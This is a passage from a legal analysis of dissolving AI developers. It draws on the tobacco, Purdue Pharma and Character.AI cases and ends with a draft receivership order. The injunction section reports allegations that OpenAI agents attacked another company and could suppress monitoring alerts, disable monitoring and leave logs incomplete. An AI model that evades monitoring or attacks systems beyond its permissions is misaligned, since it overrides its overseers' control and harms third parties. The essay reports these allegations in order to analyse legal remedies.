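Removing directors makes sense when a few people are responsible for the misconduct, as a jury found in the National Rifle Association case. Whether an attorney general can seek removal depends on where the company is incorporated. New York lets its attorney general sue to remove a director of a New York business corporation for cause. In Delaware, only the corporation or a stockholder can ask a court to remove a director, and only after a court has convicted the director of a related felony or found that the director was disloyal to the company. Delaware's attorney general therefore has no direct way to remove the directors of OpenAI Group or Anthropic, but may have an indirect way at OpenAI, because the attorney general oversees charities, including the foundation that appoints the Group's directors.

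Replacing a company's directors would probably make little difference if the old ones were responding to competition. Bonta attributes the Hugging Face attack to a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The new directors would face the same investors and rivals, so they would need some protection from them, such as a court order forbidding the company to release a model before completing certain tests.

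Courts rarely force a company to sell a business, even in antitrust cases. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, despite having ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. A sale is also badly suited to a safety problem, because the buyer would get the same model weights and might be less careful with them. If the court split a developer in two, both halves might keep a copy of the weights.

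### Could an injunction do everything dissolution would do?

There is a good argument that a lesser court order could stop a company's dangerous conduct with less harm than dissolution. A judge can forbid the company from training or releasing a dangerous model, require it to delete one, and punish disobedience as contempt of court, with daily fines or even jail for managers. Under such an order, customers can keep using the company's safe products, and most employees keep their jobs. If the judge turns out to be wrong about the danger, the company can resume its work, whereas a dissolved company would be hard to put back together.

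An injunction can also name and bind the people who ran the company, whereas dissolution alone leaves them free to start another one. Texas and the Florida Attorney General have both sued Altman personally, so a court could bar him from repeating the conduct at a new company. Injunctions normally cover employees and anyone else who knowingly helps a defendant disobey.

The usual objection to a lesser order is that courts cannot supervise frontier research, and California's allegations support it. If Bonta is right, OpenAI did not notice for days that hundreds of its own agents were attacking another company. He also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Boone reports that a month later the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A court's expert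 would depend largely on the company's own logs. If an agent's tampering has left those logs incomplete, the expert will miss what the company missed.

An order short of dissolution is also hard to word. A judge can punish a company for contempt only if the order made clear what the company had to do. An order to maintain "adequate safeguards" is too vague for that, while a detailed list of technical requirements could be out of date within months. The parties can ask the judge to change the list, but they will often disagree about how, and resolving each disagreement takes time.

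Courts have supervised complicated technology before. After the federal antitrust case against Microsoft, a 2002 judgment created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code and staff. The committee's work shows that a judge can get expert help and enough access to use it. But most of the judgment was supposed to last five years and ran until 2011, largely because Microsoft took so long to produce usable technical documents for its competitors. A similar delay in securing a test environment could allow many more intrusions.

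The objection is much weaker against a simple ban than against a duty to be careful. Deciding whether safeguards are good enough takes ongoing expert judgment. Checking that a company has stopped large training runs is easier, because those runs occupy big data centers for weeks or months and many employees know about them. An inspector could check computing records and power use, and a single whistleblower could expose a violation.

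A simple ban can still do great damage to a developer. If the company could not train better models for three years, many of its researchers would leave and its investors would probably stop funding it. It would still exist legally but would lose most of what made it valuable. The claim that an injunction does less damage than dissolution is therefore convincing for narrow orders, such as a requirement to secure the test environment, but doubtful for an order as broad as the one the nonprofits want.

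Dissolution also requires supervision. A receiver would have to decide whether to keep the models running, who could have access to them and who could buy them, and would know less about them than the managers who had been replaced. But this supervision would end when the winding up did, whereas an injunction against dangerous research might have to last as long as the research was dangerous.

Neither remedy does much to restrain competitors if it applies to only one company. OpenAI's rivals could hire its researchers and win its customers while it obeyed an injunction or went through dissolution. The nonprofits' suit has an advantage because it covers five developers. Those developers might have trouble agreeing among themselves to slow down, since a separate lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to do so. A court order binding all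 five would largely avoid that problem, although developers in China could carry on.

Dissolution adds the most beyond a lesser order when a company has disobeyed a clear order or has hidden so much that no monitor could trust its records. An attorney general who wants to keep dissolution available should therefore first seek an injunction whose terms an outsider can check. For example, the order could forbid training runs above a stated amount of computing power until an independent evaluator has inspected the test environment, and require the company to report every loss of control within 24 hours. Compliance would remove much of the danger, and any violations would be easy to prove in a suit to dissolve the company.

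## What happened to the business in the tobacco and Purdue cases

In 1998 New York sued to dissolve two organizations that cigarette companies had set up to fund research and to lobby. In 2026 a bankruptcy plan ended Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Both cases ended organizations that had helped mislead the public about a dangerous product, but the products stayed on sale. The reasons they stayed on sale matter to anyone who wants to stop an AI developer's activities by dissolving it.

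### New York's suit against the tobacco organizations

The two organizations grew out of a committee that tobacco manufacturers, growers and warehousemen founded in 1954 to fund research on smoking and health. The committee also handled public relations, but by 1958 the industry had conceded that one body could not easily do both jobs, according to SNAC's *New York (State). Dept. of Law*, an archival record. The industry created the Tobacco Institute for public relations and left research grants to the Council for Tobacco Research. Smokers later sued both alongside the manufacturers. In *Phyllis Small et al*, a 1998 New York appeals court opinion, Rosenberger called them "research and lobbying organizations created by the tobacco companies".

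Both tobacco groups were New York nonprofit corporations, so the state's attorney general could seek to dissolve them, as a successor later tried to do with the National Rifle Association. Attorney General Dennis Vacco sued in 1998, accusing them of posing as independent sources of information while working to protect cigarette sales, which he considered an abuse of their nonprofit status. He also asked for receivers to be appointed, a sensible precaution when a defendant's funders may want to get rid of its files.

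The Council agreed with Vacco on a plan of dissolution before any trial. No judge had to decide whether his grounds were good enough, so the case is a weak precedent for a suit that a developer contests.

In November 1998 the largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, and the states gave up their claims for the cost of treating smokers. The agreement required the Council to dissolve under Vacco's plan and the Institute to dissolve under a plan that the manufacturers would negotiate with New York. It also ended a third body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*, the companies may never re-establish the Council but may re-establish the other two under rules meant to increase oversight. In 2000 Philip Morris started its own research program, which critics regarded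 as the Center's successor.

None of the three organizations sold cigarettes. They had staff, files and their members' money, while the manufacturers had the factories, brands and customers. Dissolving the organizations therefore left the cigarette trade unchanged. They also still had to answer for their past conduct in court. Leagle's *Eastern States Health & Welfare Fund et al*, a New York decision from 2000, still lists the Council and the Institute as defendants with their own lawyers.

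### Why the manufacturers survived

New York had not chartered the main manufacturers. Philip Morris was a Virginia company and R.J. Reynolds a New Jersey one, so New York could at most have barred them from doing business in the state.

But the states also had a financial reason not to shut the manufacturers down. The companies agreed to pay them about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and the payments continue after that. NYPIRG (2019), a New York campaign group, describes the money as compensation for what smoking costs the states' Medicaid programs, which cover people on low incomes. Each year's payment depends on how many cigarettes the companies ship, so a state that put Philip Morris out of business would have cut its own income.

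The states acted on that interest in 2003, less than five years after settling with the industry. An Illinois judge had ordered Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a consumer fraud verdict. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next settlement payment, and more than 30 states asked for a smaller bond.

The manufacturers lost little by giving up the two organizations, which had become targets in lawsuits. They probably lost more from the restrictions on their own marketing. According to Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*, the companies had to give up billboards, cartoons, branded merchandise and advertising aimed at people under 18, and about 40 more tobacco companies later accepted the same terms. R.J. Reynolds, one of the original signatories, has posted the full text on its website as *Master Settlement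 Agreement* (2024).

### The documents and the 2006 judgment

The agreement required the manufacturers to have the organizations preserve their records on smoking and health. Researchers can now search a public archive of 14 million industry documents, which the American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* describes as covering advertising, research and political activities. Some of the documents show how companies targeted young people. The archive has been very valuable to historians and later plaintiffs, but the states did not need dissolution to obtain it, because most of the documents came from the manufacturers, who had to disclose them in lawsuits and then publish them under the settlement.

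The federal government brought its own case against the manufacturers under the civil part of the racketeering law. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris USA* that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, secondhand smoke, "light" cigarettes and their marketing to the young. She also found that the main manufacturers were still deceiving people despite the 1998 settlement and the loss of the two organizations, and would probably continue unless a court stopped them.

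The racketeering law allows a judge to order the "dissolution or reorganization of any enterprise", but the government did not ask Kessler to dissolve the manufacturers. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up their past profits. She banned false health claims and terms such as "low tar", and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The companies litigated over the wording for so long that the first corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017, more than eleven years after the judgment.

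### Purdue's two guilty pleas

Purdue's first guilty plea, in 2007, came from the Purdue Frederick Company, a New York corporation founded in 1892. The company admitted that its staff had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, with intent to defraud or mislead. Brownlee (2007), the federal prosecutor, told the Senate in *Testimony of The Honorable John L. Brownlee* that annual prescriptions for the drug rose from about 300,000 in 1996 to nearly 6 million in 2001. An affiliate, Purdue Pharma, would continue to sell OxyContin under a five-year compliance agreement with the federal health department. It mattered which company pleaded guilty because a conviction can exclude a company from Medicare and Medicaid.

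Purdue Frederick agreed to pay $600 million, which Brownlee put at 90% of its profit on OxyContin during the offence. The criminal fine made up only $500,000 of that, which was the legal maximum. The rest was mainly forfeited money and civil settlements, according to *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, Judge Jones's opinion accepting the deal. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors and paid $34.5 million between them. Jones called the question of prison "a close one" but did not imprison them because the government had not proved that they knew of the wrongdoing.

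Brownlee expected the convictions to serve as a strong warning to other drug companies. But Purdue Pharma itself later admitted to a conspiracy that began in May 2007, the month newspapers reported the first plea, and lasted until at least March 2017, spanning the entire compliance agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, the company marketed opioids to more than 100 health care providers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting them to illegal use. It also misled the Drug Enforcement Administration and paid two doctors to prescribe more opioids.

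An attorney general could have built a strong dissolution case on the repeated crimes, the huge harm to the public, and the failure of a milder remedy, but no state appears to have tried. The states sued mostly for money and for orders against deceptive marketing. In September 2019, facing about 2,600 lawsuits, Purdue filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it negotiates with creditors.

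Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020. Arthur Andersen had lost its clients after a single indictment, but Purdue kept selling OxyContin while in bankruptcy. Its penalties were a $3.544 billion fine, $2 billion in forfeiture and a $2.8 billion civil settlement, though most of that money was never likely to reach the government. ProgramBusiness' *Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Felonies Over OxyContin Sales* (2020), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, explains that prosecutors had agreed to rank billions of dollars behind other debts, where the government might collect less than one cent on the dollar.

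### Who chose the ending

Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, came up with the idea of keeping the business alive for the public's benefit, proposing in 2019 to turn the company into a "public trust". In October 2020, 25 attorneys general, including Delaware's, opposed the idea in a letter to the U.S. attorney general (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2020). They wanted the business sold to private owners, as had happened with Insys, another bankrupt opioid maker. They argued that a government could not police an opioid company impartially while benefiting from its sales, and that a private sale might raise more money upfront. They also objected that the Sacklers wanted the company preserved "as a family legacy".

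A week later the Justice Department announced a deal that instead required Purdue to leave bankruptcy as a public benefit company. The department gave creditors a strong financial reason to accept those terms. Its $2 billion forfeiture claim ranked ahead of almost everyone else's, but the department would credit up to $1.775 billion against that claim for value that Purdue passed to state, local and tribal governments. The full credit would reduce the amount the department collected to $225 million. Without the credit, the department could take the first $2 billion, and other creditors might get nothing.

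The credit was a large part of why states that had opposed the plan later voted for it, but they had other reasons too. A drug business is worth more with its staff, licences and customers in place than as used equipment. Purdue's future profits could pay for addiction treatment, and its factories could supply overdose medicines at cost. Some patients in severe pain still needed its drugs. Fighting over the assets for years would have used up money that the creditors wanted.

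The states also won a change that partly answered their objection. Purdue Pharma (2021) announced that, under the first plan, trusts for states, localities and tribes would own the successor company. Under the final plan, an independent foundation owns it, although some of the profits still go to the creditors' trusts.

### The plan that failed and the plan that passed

A bankruptcy judge approved the first plan in 2021. The Sacklers eventually agreed to contribute between $5.5 billion and $6 billion, and in return the plan protected them from opioid lawsuits, including suits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that protection 5–4. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, and the Court held that bankruptcy law did not allow a judge to release claims against them without the claimants' consent.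 The Court did not question what the plan would do with the company.

The parties went back to mediation. Judge Sean Lane approved a new plan on November 18, 2025, and gave his reasons in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Bench Ruling* (2025). More than 99% of voting creditors accepted the plan. Among people with personal injury claims, 54,599 accepted it and 222 rejected it. Claimants could now choose whether to release the Sacklers from liability. Those who did would receive extra money, and those who refused kept the right to sue them.

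The plan provides about $7.4 billion:

- **The Sacklers** pay up to $7 billion over fifteen years. According to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026), they paid more than $1.5 billion on the first day and owe about $500 million in May 2027, the same in 2028 and $400 million in 2029.
- **Purdue** paid about $900 million on the first day.
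- **Individual victims** receive up to $865 million of the total, or about 12%, by the count in Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an account by Purdue's own lawyers. Most of the rest goes to governments and other institutions, largely for treatment and prevention.

These sums are small compared with the damage. An expert for government claimants put the upper estimate of Purdue's opioid liability at $8.8 trillion, more than a thousand times what the plan provides. Creditors settled partly because the family's wealth would be hard to collect. The Sacklers' witnesses testified that much of it was in complex trusts, and that a court on the island of Jersey might stop creditors from reaching some of them. Ending Purdue could not by itself recover money that its owners had already taken out.

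### From Purdue to Knoa

The last obstacle was Purdue's criminal sentence, pending since its 2020 plea. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed it on April 28, 2026, after hours of statements from people who had lost relatives or struggled with addiction (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*). The sentence repeated the condition about the successor (U.S. Department of Justice, *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*). The plan took effect three days later.

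Purdue stopped operating that day, and a new company, Knoa Pharma LLC, took over substantially all of its noncash assets, along with $135 million to fund operations. The nonprofit Knoa Foundation owns the whole company. According to the launch statement from Knoa Pharma (2026), nobody on either organization's board has worked with Purdue before. Knoa still makes opioids but may not promote them, and former Montana governor Steve Bullock monitors its compliance. It must also use its business to address the opioid crisis, for example by supplying overdose medicines at no profit.

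Below board level, much stayed the same. Knoa has its headquarters in Stamford, Connecticut, as Purdue did, and its first chief executive had been Purdue's chief legal officer. The launch statement lists 550 employees, but that number may be out of date because the same listing still names Purdue's former chief executive. Michael Goettler, who came from outside the company, took over as permanent chief executive on July 6 (Knoa Pharma, 2026).

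Critics thought this left too much of the business intact. According to BINJ's *Just Say Knoa* (2026), some wanted Purdue broken up and sold in parts. That would have eliminated the organization but not the demand for OxyContin, and a buyer of the brand might have been free to advertise it. The 25 attorneys general made the better argument for a breakup, which was that governments should not depend on an opioid company's profits.

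The legal disputes were continuing as of summer 2026. A court order that had shielded the Sacklers from many lawsuits expired on May 1, and Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026) confirms that claimants who did not release them may now sue. On July 2, one branch of the family asked Lane to make a man withdraw a suit he had filed without a lawyer, arguing that the plan prohibited the suit, according to Debtwire's *Sackler family moves to enjoin Purdue Pharma-related litigation*. Appeals against the plan were also pending in May, according to ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma*. The family's next large payment is due in May 2027.

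### Dissolution as a punishment

| | Tobacco organizations | Purdue Pharma |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route | New York dissolution suit, then a settlement with 46 states | Guilty pleas and a bankruptcy plan |
| Years taken | Less than one to agree on dissolution; longer to finish winding up | Nearly seven in bankruptcy; almost ten from the start of the states' joint investigation |
| What ended | Two nonprofit corporations, plus a third research body | Purdue Pharma and the Sacklers' ownership |
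| What continued | The manufacturers, their brands and cigarette sales | OxyContin production, under a new owner that may not promote it |
| Who paid | The manufacturers, who raised cigarette prices | Mostly the Sacklers, with a smaller sum from Purdue |

The tobacco case is good evidence that a state can quickly close an organization whose backers no longer want to defend it. But the companies that profited from the deception kept their charters and recovered much of the cost from smokers, so the case is poor evidence about punishing a business. Similarly, if an attorney general dissolved a lobbying group funded by AI developers, even one that had misled the public, the developers would still have their models and could hire the group's staff.

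Purdue is closer to what a case against a developer would involve, since the company that broke the law ended. Its owners lost a business that had made them very rich, and they are barred from ever selling opioids in the United States again. But they had proposed giving up the company before they knew how much they would have to pay, and by then the lawsuits had made their shares almost worthless. The heavier punishment was the money they had to return, which the states and other creditors got by pressing claims against the family. They could have pressed those claims whether or not Purdue survived.

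Dissolution also came too late to protect the public from Purdue's marketing. Early in the bankruptcy, the court had banned Purdue from promoting opioids, at the company's request, and it later added an independent monitor. Those restrictions were in force for more than six years before Purdue ceased to exist, and Knoa now operates under similar ones. This supports the argument for seeking an injunction first, although Purdue had a strong reason to obey while it needed the court to approve its bankruptcy plan. A profitable developer that didn't need a judge's goodwill might resist.

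Tobacco payments to the states rise with cigarette sales, and Knoa's profits help fund the creditors' trusts. A state that accepted a share of an AI developer's future revenue as compensation would similarly lose money whenever it restricted that developer's most profitable models. The state would be freer to act if the owners instead paid a fixed sum early.

A court that followed the Purdue plan would transfer a developer's models, computers and researchers to a successor with a public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI Group already have a public purpose in their charters, so changing the legal form would add little. Purdue's successor, Knoa, differs from it in having a ban on promotion, an outside monitor and an owner that does not need profits. A judge could impose the first two on an existing developer by injunction, so only the change of owner would require taking the company away from the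 people who control it.

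## What happens to models, data and staff when an AI company is wound up

A court that dissolves an AI developer must still decide what happens to the company's assets. A receiver would normally sell them all. If the state sued because the models were dangerous, selling the models conflicts with the purpose of the suit, because they would still exist and the highest bidder may be a rival developer.

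No court appears to have wound up a frontier developer. The nearest case is Character.AI, a chatbot company that voluntarily filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. No state had asked a court to dissolve it, and its models were below the frontier, but its sale has raised many of the questions that a receiver for a larger developer would face.

### What a receiver does

The court's order first transfers the directors' powers to the receiver, who can then instruct staff and demand property from others. Model weights are harder to secure than an office because they are files, and copies may exist in several data centers, in backups, and on the servers of cloud companies that sell access to the model. An employee with the right permissions could copy the weights before the receiver has found every existing copy. The receiver therefore needs engineers who can restrict access within hours, and some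 must be the company's own staff because outsiders will not know the systems.

Next, the receiver makes an inventory. Delaware's code requires receivers of insolvent companies to file an itemized list of assets with their probable value, and a judge would want the same in a dissolution case. A developer's list would include released and unreleased models, training data, software, chips, contracts and user records. It should also show who else has rights in them. Under terms announced in October 2025, for example, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models until 2032, so a buyer of those models might have to share them. Training data can be hard to sell because publishers often forbid developers to pass on licensed material.

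The receiver must decide which services to keep running. Hospitals, software companies and government offices may have built a model into their systems, and many would need weeks of testing before they could switch to another developer's model. If the danger comes from one new model, the receiver can turn it off and keep older ones available while customers arrange replacements. But a frontier developer can spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and a receiver who has to borrow to pay for it will be under pressure to sell quickly.

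Chips that the company owns are easy to sell. Rented computing power depends on a contract that may let the cloud company cancel when a receiver takes over. Federal bankruptcy law generally blocks such clauses, but a state receivership gives no comparable general protection, so the receiver would need to reach an agreement with the cloud companies in the first few days.

A court will not order a researcher to keep working for a company, and California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids departing staff from taking files, but they keep their general skills and much of what they have learned. The receiver can offer bonuses to staff who stay, and should offer them to the security team first, since its members have little reason to remain at a company that is about to close.

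Creditors then file their claims, and the receiver disputes the doubtful ones. The receiver sells the company's assets with the court's approval and pays the valid claims in the order the law sets, so people harmed by the company's AI agents may be paid after lenders who hold security over those assets. Shareholders get whatever is left. The receiver then files a final account, and the court ends the appointment.

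### Why the best price points to a rival

A receiver must try to get the best price reasonably available. The companies best able to use a frontier model are usually other developers, which already have chips, engineers and customers. Antitrust authorities might object to a sale to the market leader, but their concern is competition, so they could well approve one to a smaller rival with weaker safeguards.

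A market leader with a better model of its own may not want the weights, and might bid only for the researchers and the data center contracts. A company a year behind would gain far more from the weights and might pay more for them. It could also publish them, and no court could then recall them.

The receiver could raise more money by licensing the same model to several buyers, in which case dissolution would increase the number of companies that have it.

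A judge does not have to accept this result. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon contaminated property in violation of state laws that protected public health, even though abandoning it would have saved the creditors money. The case concerned waste oil and specific environmental laws, so it does not settle how a court should treat software, but it supports the argument that creditors' interests sometimes give way to public safety.

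### Security and foreign buyers

Sellers usually let bidders read confidential documents online, but a bidder who can download a model's weights has no need to buy them. The receiver should let bidders test the model only on the company's own computers and should withhold records of how it was trained until late in the sale. Bidders will probably offer less if they cannot inspect everything, but a lower price is better than giving a copy of the model to every company that enters the auction.

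The sale also creates ordinary security problems. Experienced staff leave, suppliers worry about unpaid bills, and unfamiliar lawyers and bankers ask for access. Stolen weights are harder to recover than stolen chips because nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, and the president can block a purchase. In 2019 the committee pressed a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr, reportedly over concerns about user data. Its authority can cover a business sold as a collection of assets, but may not cover a bare licence to use a model. Export controls might fill that gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced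 that May that it would not enforce the rule. A receiver would have to check whether the government had since replaced it, and should ask the court for restrictions on foreign buyers either way.

None of these checks works if the receiver does not know who the buyer is, which was a problem in the Character.AI sale.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk with AI characters, some of which present themselves as friends, romantic partners or therapists. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.AI.

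Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said a court-supervised sale offered the best chance to "maximize value for all stakeholders", according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. The platform would shut down if nobody wanted to keep it running.

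The company's managers, not a receiver, ran the sale. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), they planned to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, so a buyer would generally not inherit the old lawsuits. Disney agreed to be the lead bidder for some of the assets, with a $20 million offer that others had to beat. It wanted a licence to some of the company's intellectual property but not the app or the users' chats.

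On November 14 Character.AI chose a lead bidder for most of its remaining assets, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. The assets included all the AI models and their weights, the brand, nine patents, and users' accounts and chats, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret because disclosure might reveal the backer's investment strategy, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The judge approved the bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

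Two days after the bankruptcy began, forty attorneys general filed a notice calling for protections for children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office 2026, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*). Character.AI's standard sale contract, published in early November, left out all nine of the conditions they wanted (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office also asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on selling personal data (Smalley 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). Lucy Thomson took up the role on November 18.

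By late November the coalition had grown to 42 and included the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They objected that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some users had told the chatbots about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The company had assured users in its privacy policy that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to the states' filing, quoted in Constantin's *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026). The buyer would not have to honor requests to delete data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

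In a November 20 filing, the states asked the judge to exclude both sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The company had told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until someone has reviewed those records.

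Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1. It bid $24.7 million in cash and more than $32 million in total, including other consideration, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai promises that no accounts or associated data of users under 18 will go to the buyer, which meets one of the states' main demands. But the statement lists the AI models among the assets sold and mentions no exception for models trained on children's chats. As of December 5, the judge had not approved either sale, and the hearing on both is due on December 7 and 8.

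The case is encouraging for attorneys general in one respect, since they won a concession within two months without proving misconduct. But bankruptcy law gave them some help they would lack in a dissolution case. Congress requires an ombudsman for some sales of personal data in bankruptcy, whereas Delaware's section 284 does not mention one. States also had experience from an earlier case, having filed *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (State of Arizona et al., 2025) when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt.

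### Where the value was

Two years before the bankruptcy, Google took much of what made Character.AI valuable. It hired the founders and licensed the technology without buying the company (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*).

| Buyer | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | A reported $2.7 billion | A technology licence, founder Noam Shazeer and key members of his team |
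| Disney, 2026 (awaiting approval) | $20 million | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to some intellectual property, and certain legal claims |
| Smirks and Pangs, 2026 (awaiting approval) | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million in all | The app, brand, AI models, and adult users' accounts and chats |

The two winning bids in 2026 add up to about 2% of what Google reportedly paid. The departures probably explain much of the fall, because Google was willing to pay billions while leaving the app and its millions of users behind. They do not explain all of it, because in the meantime the company had also faced new lawsuits and lost money, and its technology had aged. Disney also planned to hire most of the remaining workforce.

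Even Google's payment kept Shazeer only until June 2026, when he left for OpenAI. A court that dissolved a developer could control the company's files and money, but its best researchers could be working for a competitor within weeks.

The price comparison is a poor guide to what a frontier developer's weights would sell for, because the model may have cost billions to train and may still be earning large sums when the receiver takes over.

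### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has made companies delete models that they built with improperly obtained data. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2021, the FTC ordered the company to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' biometric information.

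WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children. The government accused them of collecting data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. In 2022 they agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy specified data, along with any models or algorithms built with the personal information of children under 13.

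The attorneys general cited both orders in the Character.AI case. Jones argues that deleting the chats alone would not be enough, because a model can retain personal information from its training data and sometimes reveal it. The company would also keep the commercial benefit of having used the chats.

Both orders are limited precedents. The companies accepted them in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the government could force deletion on an unwilling defendant. The orders also required deletion because of where the data came from, not because of any danger from what the models could do. And a photo app can train a new face recognition model fairly cheaply, whereas a frontier developer would argue that it should not lose a model worth billions because a small share of the training data was unlawful. When Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy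 its pirated copies of their books but did not have to delete any model.

A Delaware court could probably order a model's deletion under its section 284 power over a dissolved company's assets, although no reported case appears to have tested this. The attorney general's argument would be strongest if the model was central to the abuse, for example because the company kept selling it after learning that it broke into other people's computers. If only one model had broken into computers, a judge would have much less reason to destroy the others.

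The court would also have to weigh the cost to stockholders and creditors. If the company's other assets can cover its debts, deletion costs only the stockholders, some of whom profited from the misconduct. If they can't, deletion takes money from creditors, including people the company harmed. A deletion order should therefore be easier to get against a rich developer than a bankrupt one. The attorney general could avoid much of this uncertainty by making deletion a term of a settlement, as the FTC did.

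Enforcing the order would be difficult. Customers may have modified versions of the model, a cloud company may hold a licensed copy, and other developers may have trained smaller models on its answers. The receiver can examine access logs and take sworn statements from staff, but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. Running a hidden copy of a large model would still require expensive hardware, which might stop an individual but not a rival company or a foreign government.

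### What a dissolution order should say

The plan for Purdue's successor restricted how it could sell opioids because the parties wrote those restrictions into it. An attorney general who wants similar limits on an AI model has to ask for them before the receiver starts looking for buyers. In plain words, the order could say:

1. From today, nobody may copy, move, publish or delete model weights without the receiver's written permission. The company must stop training new models.
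2. Within 14 days, the company and everyone who holds its weights must give the receiver a sworn list of all copies.
3. A technical expert with no ties to any developer will test each model and advise the court which ones are too dangerous to sell.
4. The receiver will destroy all copies of the models that the court finds too dangerous, including backups and modified versions. If a lawsuit needs a model as evidence, the court may keep one encrypted copy offline until the suit ends. The state may not use or sell it.
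5. Bidders for the other models must name their ultimate owners and show that they can protect the weights. They may test models on the company's computers but may not copy them.
6. The receiver must refuse the highest bid if the court finds that the bidder would create a substantially greater danger to the public than another bidder would.
7. The buyer must accept outside safety testing and may not publish, license or resell the weights without the court's approval. Any later owner must accept the same terms.
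8. Customers will get 90 days' notice before a safe service ends. Users may download or delete their records, and the receiver may not sell children's records.
9. The receiver will pay security staff to stay until the last model is sold or destroyed. Other employees may work wherever they like but may not take files.
10. The court will keep the power to enforce these terms after the company has ceased to exist.

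Creditors and shareholders would object most to the limits on buyers, because these would lower the sale price. The attorney general could reduce their objections by letting the receiver sell chips, offices and other harmless assets without special conditions. Supervising the terms on testing and resale would also require money, perhaps from a fund that the receiver sets aside before paying shareholders.

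Court orders are harder to enforce against cloud companies and licensees, which may not be parties to the case. A judge can usually bind people who hold property on the company's behalf, but a licensee with its own right to use a model could refuse to delete it. The attorney general should identify these licences during the investigation and, where necessary, bring the licensees into the suit.

A developer could also file for bankruptcy before the receiver finished. Federal law would normally require the receiver to hand over the property, and the bankruptcy judge might not keep the state court's terms of sale. A state can generally continue a case that protects public safety, but it may lose control of the assets. The attorney general would then have to ask the bankruptcy judge to impose the same restrictions, much as the 42 attorneys general have done with Character.AI.

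## Arthur Andersen and companies that collapse without a dissolution order

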